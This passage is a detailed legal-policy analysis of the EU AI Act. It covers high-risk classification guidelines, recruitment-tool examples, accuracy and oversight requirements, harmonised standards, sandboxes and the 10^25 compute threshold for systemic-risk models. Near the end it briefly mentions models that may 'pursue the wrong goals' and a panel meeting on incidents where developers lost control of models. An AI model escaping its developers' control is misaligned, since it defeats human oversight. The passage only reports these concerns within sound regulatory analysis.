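- A preparatory task comes before the actual assessment and provides only general input, such as references to the relevant law. A recommendation on a specific case is too much.

The Commission also says that a provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk class by adding a human who makes the final decision, since high-risk systems must have human oversight anyway. The classification depends on the task that the provider intends the system to perform.

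It also answers some of appliedAI's questions. A private firm that is legally required to look for money laundering acts on its own behalf, so its system for doing so is not high-risk under the law enforcement heading. Freelancers and platform workers count as workers under the list, whatever their contracts say. Each question was about the meaning of particular words, and one sentence was enough to settle the Commission's position on it.

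### What the recruitment examples settle

Recruitment receives unusually detailed treatment, with about 20 examples. Several involve software that handles CVs or searches for candidates:

| What the tool does | Classification in the draft |
|---|---|
| Scores applicants or ranks them for a recruiter | High-risk |
| Searches websites and databases by a recruiter's criteria and produces a shortlist | High-risk |
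| Organises the contents of CVs in a database that recruiters can search | Exempt |
| Checks a claimed professional licence against an official register | Exempt |
| Schedules interviews | Exempt |
| Looks for bias in past hiring decisions, using anonymised data | Exempt |
| Suggests changes to a CV for the applicant's own use | Not on the list |

A provider whose product closely resembles one of these examples now has a good idea of how an authority would classify it. The examples also show that classification depends on who controls a system as well as what it does. A system that an employment agency uses to recommend vacancies to jobseekers is high-risk, but a similar system that a jobseeker uses privately is not on the list.

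The boundary is less clear for systems that fall between the examples. A recruiter who searches an exempt database for "Python" and "five years' experience" gets a list of matching people, and the high-risk sourcing tool also uses skills and years of experience to produce such a list. The Commission probably means to distinguish finding words in a document from judging whether a profile fits, but modern search software does both. It can infer that someone almost certainly knows Python even if they have never written the word. The draft does not identify the point between exact word search and this kind of inference at which a database becomes a sourcing tool.

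A similar question arises with licence checks, which the Commission calls a narrow procedural task because the result is only "confirmed" or "not confirmed" and the system passes any problems on to staff. But for someone applying to be a lawyer, a missing licence decides the matter. Another of the Commission's examples is a system that tests whether would-be pilots meet the eyesight requirements for passenger flights. The Commission considers this system high-risk because the results determine eligibility. The two cases can be reconciled, since the first system looks up a recorded fact while the second measures a person's abilities. However, that distinction has more to do with evaluation than with influence on the outcome, and "influence" is the term the Act uses.

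The Commission's own vocabulary adds to the uncertainty. In the recruitment section alone, the Commission describes systems as "materially" influencing, "appreciably" influencing, "meaningfully" conditioning or "substantially" affecting a decision or a person's prospects. Lawyers tend to assume that different words have different meanings. If the Commission intends only one threshold here, it could easily remove the doubt by using one word for it.

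Profiling causes fewer problems. The draft explains that simply classifying people by age, sex or height need not be profiling, because it does not evaluate them. Profiling can also involve people other than the applicants. A tool that checks recruiters' decisions for inconsistencies would normally qualify for the exception, but not if it evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

### Chatbots and combined systems

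Software with a single purpose is relatively easy to classify. A general-purpose chatbot can sort CVs, plan a holiday or write a poem, but its provider may never mention recruitment. Article 3 defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider specifies in the instructions, marketing and technical documentation, which suggests that such a chatbot is not high-risk.

The European Commission takes a stricter view in the draft. If the provider presents the assistant as suitable for all kinds of tasks and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes those uses, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. A sentence excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising implies that the assistant can be used for them.

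The Commission has a good reason for this rule, since without it a provider could avoid every duty by describing its product vaguely. But the rule is hard to reconcile with the Act's distinction between intended purpose and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which by definition falls outside that purpose. A provider can object that the Commission uses foreseeability to broaden a concept that the legislature tied to the provider's own statements.

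If the provider clearly and consistently rules out recruitment uses, responsibility can shift to the customer. Under Article 25, a company that changes an assistant's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. A small firm that sets up a chatbot to rank applicants could become responsible for documentation and testing that it lacks the means to carry out.

The Commission takes a similar approach to attempts to divide a system into harmless parts. Suppose one module extracts skills from CVs, another compares them with the job description and a third sorts the recruiter's inbox. Each may look procedural or preparatory, but if their joint output materially influences decisions about applicants, the Commission treats them as one high-risk system. It applies the same principle to AI agents that carry out a series of linked actions. This closes a loophole that a literal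 reading of the four conditions would leave open, but it requires another judgement about which parts are "genuinely separable".

### Objections from both sides

According to *Employment Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, many organisations had hoped to use the exception to escape the high-risk class, but it offers only limited relief. Among the recruitment examples, the exception covers little more than administrative work and retrospective checks.

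The Commission argues that the exception should be interpreted narrowly because it departs from rules that protect fundamental rights. This is a standard principle of EU law, but it does not explain every example in the draft. The draft treats some targeted job advertising as high-risk, even without profiling, if it "can lead to a risk of discrimination". Almost any selection of an audience can create such a risk, but the Act requires the risk to be significant.

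In September 2023, while the Act was still being negotiated, more than 100 civil society organisations called on the legislature to remove the exception and return to the Commission's original proposal, under which every system on the list was high-risk. They objected mainly that providers would decide whether their own systems were dangerous enough to regulate, despite having a financial interest in the answer.

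A narrow reading only partly answers this complaint, because the provider still applies the test first. Under the draft, the provider's written assessment should also explain why the system does not profile anyone. In the Digital Omnibus, the EU legislature shortened the form for registering exempted systems but kept the duty to register, which it called crucial for public accountability. An authority can later reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. But the authority has to notice the mistake, and rejected job applicants will rarely know what software the employer used.

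The two objections need different remedies. Companies would benefit from further exemptions for specific tasks, which the Commission can add by delegated act if it has the evidence. Clearer wording would do little for critics of self-assessment unless someone also checked how providers apply it. Random checks of registered systems would help both groups if the results were published, because they would show which systems the authorities consider high-risk.

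### No final version yet

As of early December 2026, the Commission is not known to have adopted the final guidelines. It extended the deadline for comments on the draft from 23 June to 23 July and planned to adopt the final text by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide by the software vendor Secure Privacy. National authorities will probably start from the final version when they check how providers have classified their systems.

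The delay would have been more harmful under the original timetable, which gave providers of listed systems until 2 August 2026. They would have had only a draft to work from, and for only about ten weeks. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) points out that the guidance arrived in the same week the deadlines moved. With the new deadline of 2 December 2027, a final text at the end of 2026 would leave providers about eleven months. That is enough time to classify an existing product, but it may not be enough to redesign one that turns out to be high-risk.

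## The requirements for high-risk systems and the technical standards meant to specify them

Providers of high-risk systems have to prepare for the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. Some are fairly concrete. Article 11 refers to an annex that lists the contents of the technical documentation, and Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically. The articles on risk, data, accuracy and human oversight leave much more room for interpretation, and the legislature relied on technical standards to supply the detail.

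### Acceptable risk

Article 9 requires the provider to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and to reduce them "in as far as technically feasible" through the system's design. The provider then adds safeguards until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". The article does not specify how to measure acceptability, and the possible harms vary widely. Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025), in *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act*, count 17 fundamental rights in one recital alone, from data protection to the rights of the child. They add that hardly anyone has experience testing products against such rights.

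Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026) proposes interpreting residual risk in terms of reasonableness, following the safety regulation principle that a company must make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this principle, the company must keep reducing a risk until the burden of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

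Suppose €60,000 of extra testing would prevent a recruitment tool from wrongly rejecting 40 people. If each wrongful rejection does €1,000 of harm, the testing costs 1.5 times its benefit. That is hardly a gross disproportion, so the provider should pay for the testing. If each does €100 of harm, the testing costs 15 times its benefit and the provider can probably refuse. The principle gives the provider a method, but the result depends on the monetary value of a wrongful rejection, which the principle does not specify. Teichmann acknowledges that the Act sets no numerical thresholds for harms such as bias and that weighing them requires political and ethical judgement.

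Another obstacle is that the phrase "technically feasible" in Article 9 contains no reference to cost, so a provider that stops testing when it becomes too expensive may stop earlier than the Article allows. But another month of testing is nearly always feasible, so under a purely literal reading the provider could never finish. Some idea of reasonableness seems unavoidable, and under Teichmann's version the provider at least has to explain where it stopped and why.

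### Representative and error-free data

The Commission's 2021 proposal required training and test data to be "representative, free of errors and complete". This rule was precise, but nobody could have followed it, since every large data set contains errors. The final Article 10 improved on it with vaguer wording, which requires data to be "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors.

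"Sufficiently representative" could mean, among other things, that the data match the makeup of the population or that they include enough people from each group to measure how well the system works for them. Suppose a provider has 5,000 past job applications, and 1% of them come from people with a certain disability, the same share as among applicants in general. The shares match, but the data include only 50 such applicants. If the tool misjudges 16% of those 50, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 26%. To measure it properly, the provider would have to collect many more applications from people with the disability than their share of the population, and the data would then no longer match the population. Article 10 also requires "appropriate statistical properties", but it does not specify which of the two aims matters more.

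Freedom from error is similarly hard to define. If a retailer rejected a woman in 2019 because of her sex, a record of that rejection is accurate, but a tool that learns from it may repeat the discrimination. Article 10 separately requires the provider to look for biases and take "appropriate" measures against them.

### An appropriate level of accuracy

Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy". Suppose a filter decides which job applications a recruiter sees. Its provider tests it on 1,000 applications, 800 from group A and 200 from group B. Experienced recruiters have already judged half of each group qualified.

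| Test result | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 400 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants rejected by the filter | 24 | 28 |
| Unqualified applicants let through | 24 | 4 |
| Wrong decisions, as a share of all applicants | 6% | 16% |
| Wrongful rejections, as a share of qualified applicants | 6% | 28% |
| Unqualified applicants, as a share of those let through | 6% | 5% |

The filter makes 80 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, so the provider can truthfully advertise 92% accuracy. Whether the filter treats the groups equally depends on the measure. It is equally reliable for both groups among the applicants it lets through. But a qualified applicant from group B is more than four times as likely to be rejected as one from group A.

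The provider has to declare the level of accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use, but it chooses the metrics. Article 13 requires it to give separate results for particular groups only "when appropriate".

Suppose the provider can also retrain the filter so that it misjudges 9% of group A and 10% of group B. The new version makes 92 mistakes instead of 80, so it is less accurate overall, but its error rates for the two groups are much closer. Article 15 does not settle which version has the appropriate level of accuracy, or whether both do.

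EU equality law narrows the choice. If the groups are men and women, a filter that puts one of them at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless the employer can justify it objectively. But equality law doesn't set a general figure either. US federal guidelines from 1978 did, treating a selection rate below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate as evidence of discrimination. The filter lets through 50% of group A and 38% of group B, a ratio of 76%, which is below that threshold. But the provider could reach 80% by letting through four more unqualified people from group B, without correcting any wrongful rejections. The four-fifths threshold is useful as a warning sign, but it would be a poor definition of "appropriate".

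The meaning of "accuracy" can also differ between the Act's 24 official language versions, all of which are equally binding. *Do Differences in the Language Versions of the AI Act* uses a corpus to examine whether differences in the terms "accuracy" and "robustness" affect the technical requirements and their legal assessment. The Spanish text, for example, uses "precisión", which in everyday Spanish covers accuracy but in machine learning usually means the share of positive results that are correct. For the filter, that share is 94% in group A and 95% in group B, so a Spanish engineer who read the word in its technical sense would see no problem. A court would compare the versions and consider the article's purpose, and would probably reject that reading. The Spanish term is ambiguous rather than vague, and a corrected translation would remove the ambiguity.

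### Whether a person can oversee the system

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's result too readily. The article sets a precise rule for remote biometric identification. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. An inspector can easily check whether two people confirmed a match, but both may still approve a false one, for example because they are tired.

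Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, suggest a more exact meaning for "effective". On their account, an overseer needs four things:

- the power to change what the system does or what follows from it
- enough knowledge of the situation to see a risk and know how to reduce it
- self-control, including the ability to stay attentive
- the intention to reduce the risk

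In the job filter example, the recruiter may have full power to overrule the system but sees only the 476 applicants it lets through. The recruiter can therefore catch the 28 unqualified people among them but none of the 52 qualified people whom the filter rejected. Oversight fails here because the recruiter lacks information, and a stop button would not help. The provider could fix this by showing the recruiter a random sample of rejected applications.

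Research on whether people can oversee AI has produced mixed results. Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which people missed a system's errors because they trusted it too much, and others in which they overruled correct results because they trusted it too little. They also find it ironic that companies often buy such systems because people make mistakes, then appoint those same people to catch the system's mistakes. However, operators did find errors in some cases, and better design can help. In one approach, the system proposes a short list of answers, and a person chooses whenever the list contains more than one. This made the joint decisions more accurate for certain tasks.

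Some critics go further and want evidence that people can oversee a given system before the law relies on them to do so. A provider could then test whether oversight is "effective", for example by planting 50 known errors and counting how many the overseers find, although someone would still have to decide how many are enough.

### What the standards are supposed to add

The legislature left these questions open partly because it expected engineers to answer many of them. Since 1985, EU product law has followed what officials call the New Approach, in which legislation sets "essential requirements" and harmonised standards supply the technical detail. In its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the European Commission describes how this works for AI:

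1. The Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for particular articles.
2. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the standards and opens them to public comment.
3. The Commission checks whether the finished standards fulfil its request and the Act.
4. If they do, it publishes their references in the Official Journal, and providers who follow them gain the presumption of conformity.

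A standard on accuracy could, for example, require the provider of the job filter to report wrongful rejections separately for each group and to test enough people to keep the margin of error below three percentage points. An engineer could follow that requirement, and an inspector could check compliance. Reporting by group would also have revealed the 28% figure, which is not visible in the overall accuracy of 92%.

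It is less clear that a standard can set the acceptable gap between the groups. In its checklist for reviewing standards, the Commission requires them to contain reproducible tests and be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. It also tells drafters to avoid interpreting legal requirements. Drafters can meet both demands when they specify test methods. But if they set the largest permissible gap, they would be interpreting "appropriate". If they set no limit, the choice would be left to the provider.

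Existing international standards could not fill the gap quickly. The Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001, a widely used standard for managing AI, and found it unsuitable for the Act's rules on quality management, partly because it defines risk differently. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which can be good or bad for an organisation, while the Act's definition covers harm to people.

### One standard by October 2026

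The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force, and set a deadline of April 2025. In February 2025, it reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements and with how the standards fitted together. According to European Parliament Research, the standards bodies missed the April deadline. The Commission updated the request in June 2025 and extended the deadline to August 2025, but the standards bodies missed that date too.

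EN 18286, on quality management systems, was the first standard to be finished. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, the standard's reference appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October. The other standards were still in development on 21 October 2026.

BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) explains that the standard supports Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system. EN 18286 does not specify any of the open terms discussed above. A company that follows it can presume that its procedures meet Article 17, but not that its data are sufficiently representative or its error rates acceptable, because even a sound procedure for testing accuracy may not set a minimum level. The breast implant maker PIP, for example,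 had an approved quality management system and still sold implants filled with industrial silicone.

Even with the later deadlines, providers who want to prepare early have little to work with. The delay in the standards may also cost some of them money, because under Article 43 a provider of a biometric system on the Annex III list can assess its own compliance only if it applies harmonised standards or "common specifications", which the European Commission would write. Otherwise it needs an outside body to do the assessment. In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it was not planning common specifications at that stage but might issue guidance to fill the gaps. Guidance would be quicker, but following it would not give providers a presumption of conformity.

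### Value judgements in technical committees

The choice between measures of accuracy in the job filter example has moral consequences. A standard could count the unqualified people let through, which would serve the employer, or the people wrongly rejected, which would serve the applicants. Gornet (2025), in *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, argues that under the Act many such choices fall to technical committees at the end of the process. In ordinary product safety, a committee might decide how strong a lift cable must be, but under the Act it also has to deal with fairness.

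Gornet interviewed members of JTC 21 and found that the emphasis on fundamental rights confused many technical specialists. Large companies could send teams, while academics and civil society groups struggled to find the time and money to take part. Gornet also concludes that the committees avoid hard moral choices by keeping the standards general. The main standard, on "trustworthiness", was in danger of largely repeating principles from the Act and older ethics charters, which would leave providers without a clearer definition of terms such as "appropriate".

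These two criticisms are in tension. A more precise standard is more useful to engineers, but it contains more value judgements made by a private committee. A vague standard leaves those judgements to each provider, which is no more democratic. Gornet proposes standards for particular uses instead of general ones. A standard for recruitment software could specify which errors to count, because everyone would know who suffers from them. This approach would improve precision, but it would require many more standards from bodies that had delivered only one by October 2026. Knowing who writes the standards would also become more important.

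It is hard to find out whose interests the experts on the standards committee represent. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors corporate lobbying, complained that a few large companies dominate the work. The European Commission replied that, according to a questionnaire by one of the committee's own task groups, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts. Both statements could be true, since a company with a team of full-time experts can have more influence than a larger number of occasional participants. Outsiders cannot check either statement. The committee's internal platform shows only which national standards body appointed an expert, and "independents" could include consultants with corporate clients. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore wants consultants to disclose their clients.

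The committee is subject to some checks. Seven Commission officials follow its work without a vote, and groups representing consumers, trade unions and small businesses take part with EU funding. The consumer group ANEC, for instance, receives about €1.37 million a year for all its work on standards, not just AI. Anyone can comment on drafts during the public consultation. After publication, the European Parliament or a member state can object that a standard does not fully meet the legal requirements, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the standard's reference.

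### The legal status of standards and access to them

The Court of Justice can interpret a harmonised standard, because the standard forms part of EU law once its reference has appeared in the Official Journal. The Court ruled this in *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a dispute over a youth centre in Dublin where the floors cracked because the stone beneath them contained pyrite. The contract referred to a standard for such stone, and the Irish Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret it. The Court based its ruling partly on the Commission's control over how such standards are made. If a harmonised standard under the AI Act defines "sufficiently representative" in unclear words, the Court can therefore interpret those words as well as the Act's own.

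If standards are part of the law, people should be able to read them, but standards bodies sell them to finance their work. DIN (2026), the German standards body, charges at least €149.80 for the draft of EN 18286. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for four standards, mostly on toy safety, and the Commission had refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. The Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because citizens must be able to know the law that applies to them. By this reasoning, the Commission now has to disclose EN 18286 to anyone who asks.

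The ruling did not cover how standards are made. In a letter of April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pointed out that the Court had taken no position on agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The Commission argues that such documents are not part of EU law and that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. Its argument is a reasonable reading of the judgment but a weak answer to the concern about value judgements. A finished standard may show that the committee chose one measure of accuracy over another, but not who argued for that choice or why.

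The Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions, opened an inquiry in September 2025 after a complaint by Corporate Europe Observatory. One issue was the Commission's responsibility for the standards. In January 2025, the European Commission (2025) told the group that the Commission was "not responsible for the content" that CEN and CENELEC produce. During the inquiry, the Commission accepted that it has a central role before, during and after the drafting, but maintained that the technical content is for the standards bodies to decide.

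Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. In her decision, the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she accepted that the Commission holds the standards bodies accountable and reviews the substance of their standards before approving them. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies more transparent, and added a series of suggestions. Her office announced the outcome two days later in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

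The suggestions are not binding, and CEN and CENELEC are private organisations with their own confidentiality rules. A change in the law could achieve more. Adach (2026) reports in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* that the Commission has proposed a new regulation on standardisation with transparency and inclusivity requirements. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on it, so it may come too late for most of the first AI standards.

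### Settling the meaning in regulatory sandboxes

Companies and authorities can also work out what an open term means by applying it to a real product. Article 57 requires each member state to have at least one AI regulatory sandbox, and the deadline is now 2 August 2027. In a sandbox, a provider develops and tests a system for a limited time under a plan agreed with the authority, and the authority gives guidance on what the Act requires. A provider that follows the plan and the guidance in good faith does not face administrative fines for breaches of the Act, but it remains liable for any damage it causes. At the end, the provider receives a report that it can use to help demonstrate compliance.

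The provider of the job filter could bring both versions to a sandbox and ask whether a gap of ten percentage points is acceptable if it prevents 12 mistakes in 1,000. The authority would have to decide only for this product and this use, which is easier than setting a number for every high-risk system in the EU.

*Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some legal uncertainty is necessary for lawyers and engineers to work out what terms such as "accuracy" should mean in practice. They understand the word differently and need something concrete, such as a shared test report, to negotiate its meaning. The results can then inform guidance, standards and eventually the Act. If the legislature or a standards body fixed the meaning too early, it might choose the wrong one and leave nobody free to discover the mistake. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues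 still regard legal certainty as the long-term aim and defend uncertainty only "within reasonable bounds".

Their argument is convincing for test methods, which improve with experience. It is less reassuring for job applicants, who bear the consequences if a sandbox allows a large gap between groups and who are not automatically included in the discussion. Sandboxes can also reach only a fraction of providers. If each of the 27 member states' sandboxes handled 20 systems a year, the EU total would be 540 a year.

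Other companies can benefit from what a sandbox teaches only if the findings are published. Lewis and colleagues want authorities to share what they learn as a public good. National authorities must publish annual reports on their sandboxes, but under Article 57 the report on an individual system becomes public only if both the provider and the authority agree. A provider that has spent months finding out what "appropriate" means for recruitment software has little reason to agree, since publication would help its competitors.

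## General-purpose models with systemic risk: a numerical threshold beside an open definition

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties of providers of general-purpose AI models since August 2026. The heaviest duties fall on providers of models with "systemic risk". The Act defines that term very loosely but pairs it with an exact threshold. It presumes that a model is capable enough to belong in this class if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (additions or multiplications of two numbers).

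### The definition and the presumption

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". It must also be able to spread "at scale" through products that other companies build on these models.

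*Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) compares the Act's concept of systemic risk with the term's older use in finance, where it means the risk that one institution's failure will bring down others. Economists have studied such failures closely, most recently after 2008. The Act's concept is much broader because it also covers harm that arises from how people use a model, and there are few past cases to learn from.

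A model that helps a single user make a dangerous virus might pose a systemic risk, and so might one that answers 60 million Europeans' political questions with a slight bias towards one party. But a provider cannot tell from the definition how strong the bias must be to count as a systemic risk.

Recital 111 of the Act, reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's website, describes high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" models. Carey calls this definition recursive because its content changes whenever someone releases a better model. It is also ambiguous, because the comparison could be with the best models at the time of release or with the best models today. On the second reading, a model from 2024 could drop out of the class as its competitors improve, even though its own capabilities haven't changed.

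*Article 51*, as reproduced on activeMind.legal, puts a model in the systemic-risk class if technical evaluation shows that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. The 10²⁵ threshold applies to the first criterion. A provider whose model crosses it must notify the Commission and may argue that the model lacks such capabilities, but under Article 52(2) this should succeed only "exceptionally". Otherwise, the provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

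### Calculating training compute

Engineers have a simple estimate for a dense model, which uses all its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on every token (a word or part of a word):

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. Two invented models show how this works near the threshold:

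| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 100 billion | 100 billion |
| Training tokens | 17 trillion | 16 trillion |
| Estimated compute | 1.02 × 10²⁵ | 9.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Presumption of high-impact capabilities | Applies | Does not apply |

Users would hardly notice a difference between the two models, but only Model A's provider has to notify the Commission. Any exact threshold has this effect. The advantage is that both providers can do the calculation before training, and neither needs a lawyer to interpret the result.

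The threshold applies to the total number of operations, not the number per second, so using slower computers does not keep a model below it. According to Carey, the total includes the main training run, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. If Model B's developer uses another 5 × 10²³ operations for fine-tuning, the total rises to 1.01 × 10²⁵ and the presumption applies. Providers near the threshold therefore need good records and a clear rule on what to count. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, warn that such thresholds are less clear-cut than they look and that companies may try to game them.

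### A good measure of size and a poor measure of risk

Meyers and colleagues summarise the case for compute thresholds. Language models have tended to perform better the more compute their developers used, and supporters of thresholds assume that more capable models can do more damage if someone misuses them or if they pursue the wrong goals. Supporters also value compute because it is objective, known early in a model's life and open to outside verification, whereas a "significant impact on the Union market" is none of these.

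However, developers can also improve a model without training it on more data. In distillation, a large "teacher" model trains a smaller "student" to produce similar results at a fraction of the cost. Developers can also choose training data more carefully, or let the trained model use more compute on each answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its V3 model so that only 37 billion parameters are active for each token, and trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate, that took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold, but V3 competed with much larger models when it appeared.

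The threshold becomes outdated in two opposite ways. As computers get cheaper, more developers cross 10²⁵ operations with models that are no longer exceptional, so the threshold covers too many models. As methods improve, developers can reach a dangerous level of capability with less compute, so it also covers too few. Suppose that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. A capability that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 2024 would then take about 3.3 × 10²⁴ in 2026, well below the threshold. Updating the number cannot solve both problems, because raising it would exempt the harmless large models but miss more of the dangerous small ones, and lowering it would do the reverse.

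Carey gives an example from fisheries of an exact rule that outlasted its scientific basis. The EU regulated the mesh size of fishing nets so that small fish could escape, on the theory that this would protect stocks. Inspectors could still measure the nets, but scientists later questioned the practice because removing the largest fish leaves fewer that will breed large offspring.

A provider can determine quite reliably from the 10²⁵ threshold whether it has to notify the Commission, so Carey's stronger claim that the threshold provides no certainty goes too far. But the threshold does not specify which risks to look for or how far to reduce them.

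### How many models exceed the threshold, and who can change it

According to Carey, around 25 models were above the 10²⁵ threshold in 2025, all from private companies. No more recent count is known, but the number has almost certainly grown. Carey cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the training compute of leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year, or about tenfold every year and a half. In December 2024, 63 models were at 10²⁴, a tenth of the threshold.

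The legislature expected the threshold to need changing. The Commission can adjust it by delegated act, and can designate an individual model below it as having systemic risk. Carey predicted that the Commission would use delegated acts often because compute was growing fast. As of early December 2026, the Commission is not known to have changed the threshold or designated a model. One possible reason is that the models that have caused the most concern exceed the threshold anyway.

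Designation is meant to catch small but capable models that the threshold misses, but its criteria are also open to interpretation. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that publishes an annotated copy of the Act, the criteria in Annex XIII include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the amount of compute, and the types of input and output. The Commission also considers a model's reach. Carey points out that the annex does not specify how to weigh these criteria. The provider of a small model that is very good at hacking but has few users therefore cannot predict whether the Commission will designate it.

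A panel of 60 independent experts can alert the European Commission to systemic risks and advise it on classification, according to the Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page. On 9 October 2026, the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

### The numbers in the 2025 guidelines

A provider has to know whether its model is general-purpose before it considers systemic risk. The Act's test, "a wide range of distinct tasks", does not define "wide". In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission decided that a precise list of tasks was not feasible and again relied on compute.

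| Number | Source | What it helps to decide | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ operations | Guidelines | Whether a model that generates language, images or video is general-purpose | Indication only |
| One-third of the original model's training compute | Guidelines | Whether a company that modifies a model becomes a provider itself | Indication only |
| 10²⁵ operations | Article 51 | Whether a model has high-impact capabilities | Presumption that the provider can contest |

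Meyers and colleagues explain that the Commission chose 10²³ to capture models with at least a billion parameters, the size that recital 98 mentions. The match is loose, because by the usual estimate a billion-parameter model reaches 10²³ only if it is trained on about 17 trillion tokens, as many as the much larger Model A. With two trillion tokens, it would reach only 1.2 × 10²². The Commission acknowledges that compute is an imperfect proxy, and a model above 10²³ is not general-purpose if it can perform only a narrow set of tasks.

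The one-third criterion is much more helpful to ordinary companies. Suppose a bank fine-tunes Model A on a billion tokens of its own documents. That takes about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a hundredth of 1% of the original compute and far below the criterion of 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations. The bank can be confident that it has not become the provider of a general-purpose model. Before the guidelines, it would have had to judge how much modification would make it one.

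The guidelines only partly cover distillation. If a provider distils its own large model, the Commission treats the smaller one as part of the same model. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes that smaller variants therefore still count as general-purpose if the larger model did. This does not apply when another company distils the model. Two distilled models with the same abilities can thus have different legal positions depending on who trained them, even though, as Meyers and colleagues argue, a smaller model may well inherit the risks of the larger one.

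### Should a law refer to a particular technology?

Meyers and colleagues argue that compute thresholds violate technological neutrality, the principle that a law should not favour one technical design over another. A developer that trains one huge model has more duties than one that combines several small models into an equally capable product. They wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members include regulators, companies and universities. CERRE received support or input for the project from Amazon and Microsoft, among others. These companies have a commercial interest in the issue, though the paper states that they bear no responsibility for its contents.

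The paper suggests the number of users as a better simple threshold. It is easier to measure, harder to game and independent of any technique, and it reflects the idea that risk grows with the number of people exposed. But a provider can estimate compute before training, while it learns the number of users only after release. A user threshold would also miss a model that a company gives to only a few customers because its hacking capabilities make wider release too dangerous.

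Meyers and colleagues accept that the compute threshold was useful at first because it let the Commission start work without a long argument about capabilities. They expect it to become less useful as the AI Office gains experience. EU merger law keeps its turnover thresholds because thousands of companies in every industry need to know quickly whether the law applies to their deals. Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, so the AI Office could examine each model. This is consistent with the theory that precise rules are worthwhile when the regulated acts are frequent and similar.

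Examining models individually requires staff, however. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, fewer than a third of the office's employees worked on AI safety before its enforcement powers took effect. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36 people. With a team that small, the Commission has good reason to keep a first test that takes little work, even if it is crude, and spend its time on the models the test selects.

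The paper's criticism is most convincing for AI agents, because their risk depends heavily on what access the customer gives them, which training compute does not measure. Carey sees a related gap in how the Act separates models from systems. A company that builds a product on a model with systemic risk usually has only transparency duties, unless the product is a high-risk system, even though the model affects people through such products.

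### How the Code of Practice fills in the definition

Once a model is classed as posing systemic risk, its provider needs to know which risks to assess. The main guidance is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document completed in July 2025. In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs describe themselves as independent experts whom the Commission appointed to lead the drafting. Over a thousand interested parties took part in the consultation, including the companies that build the models.

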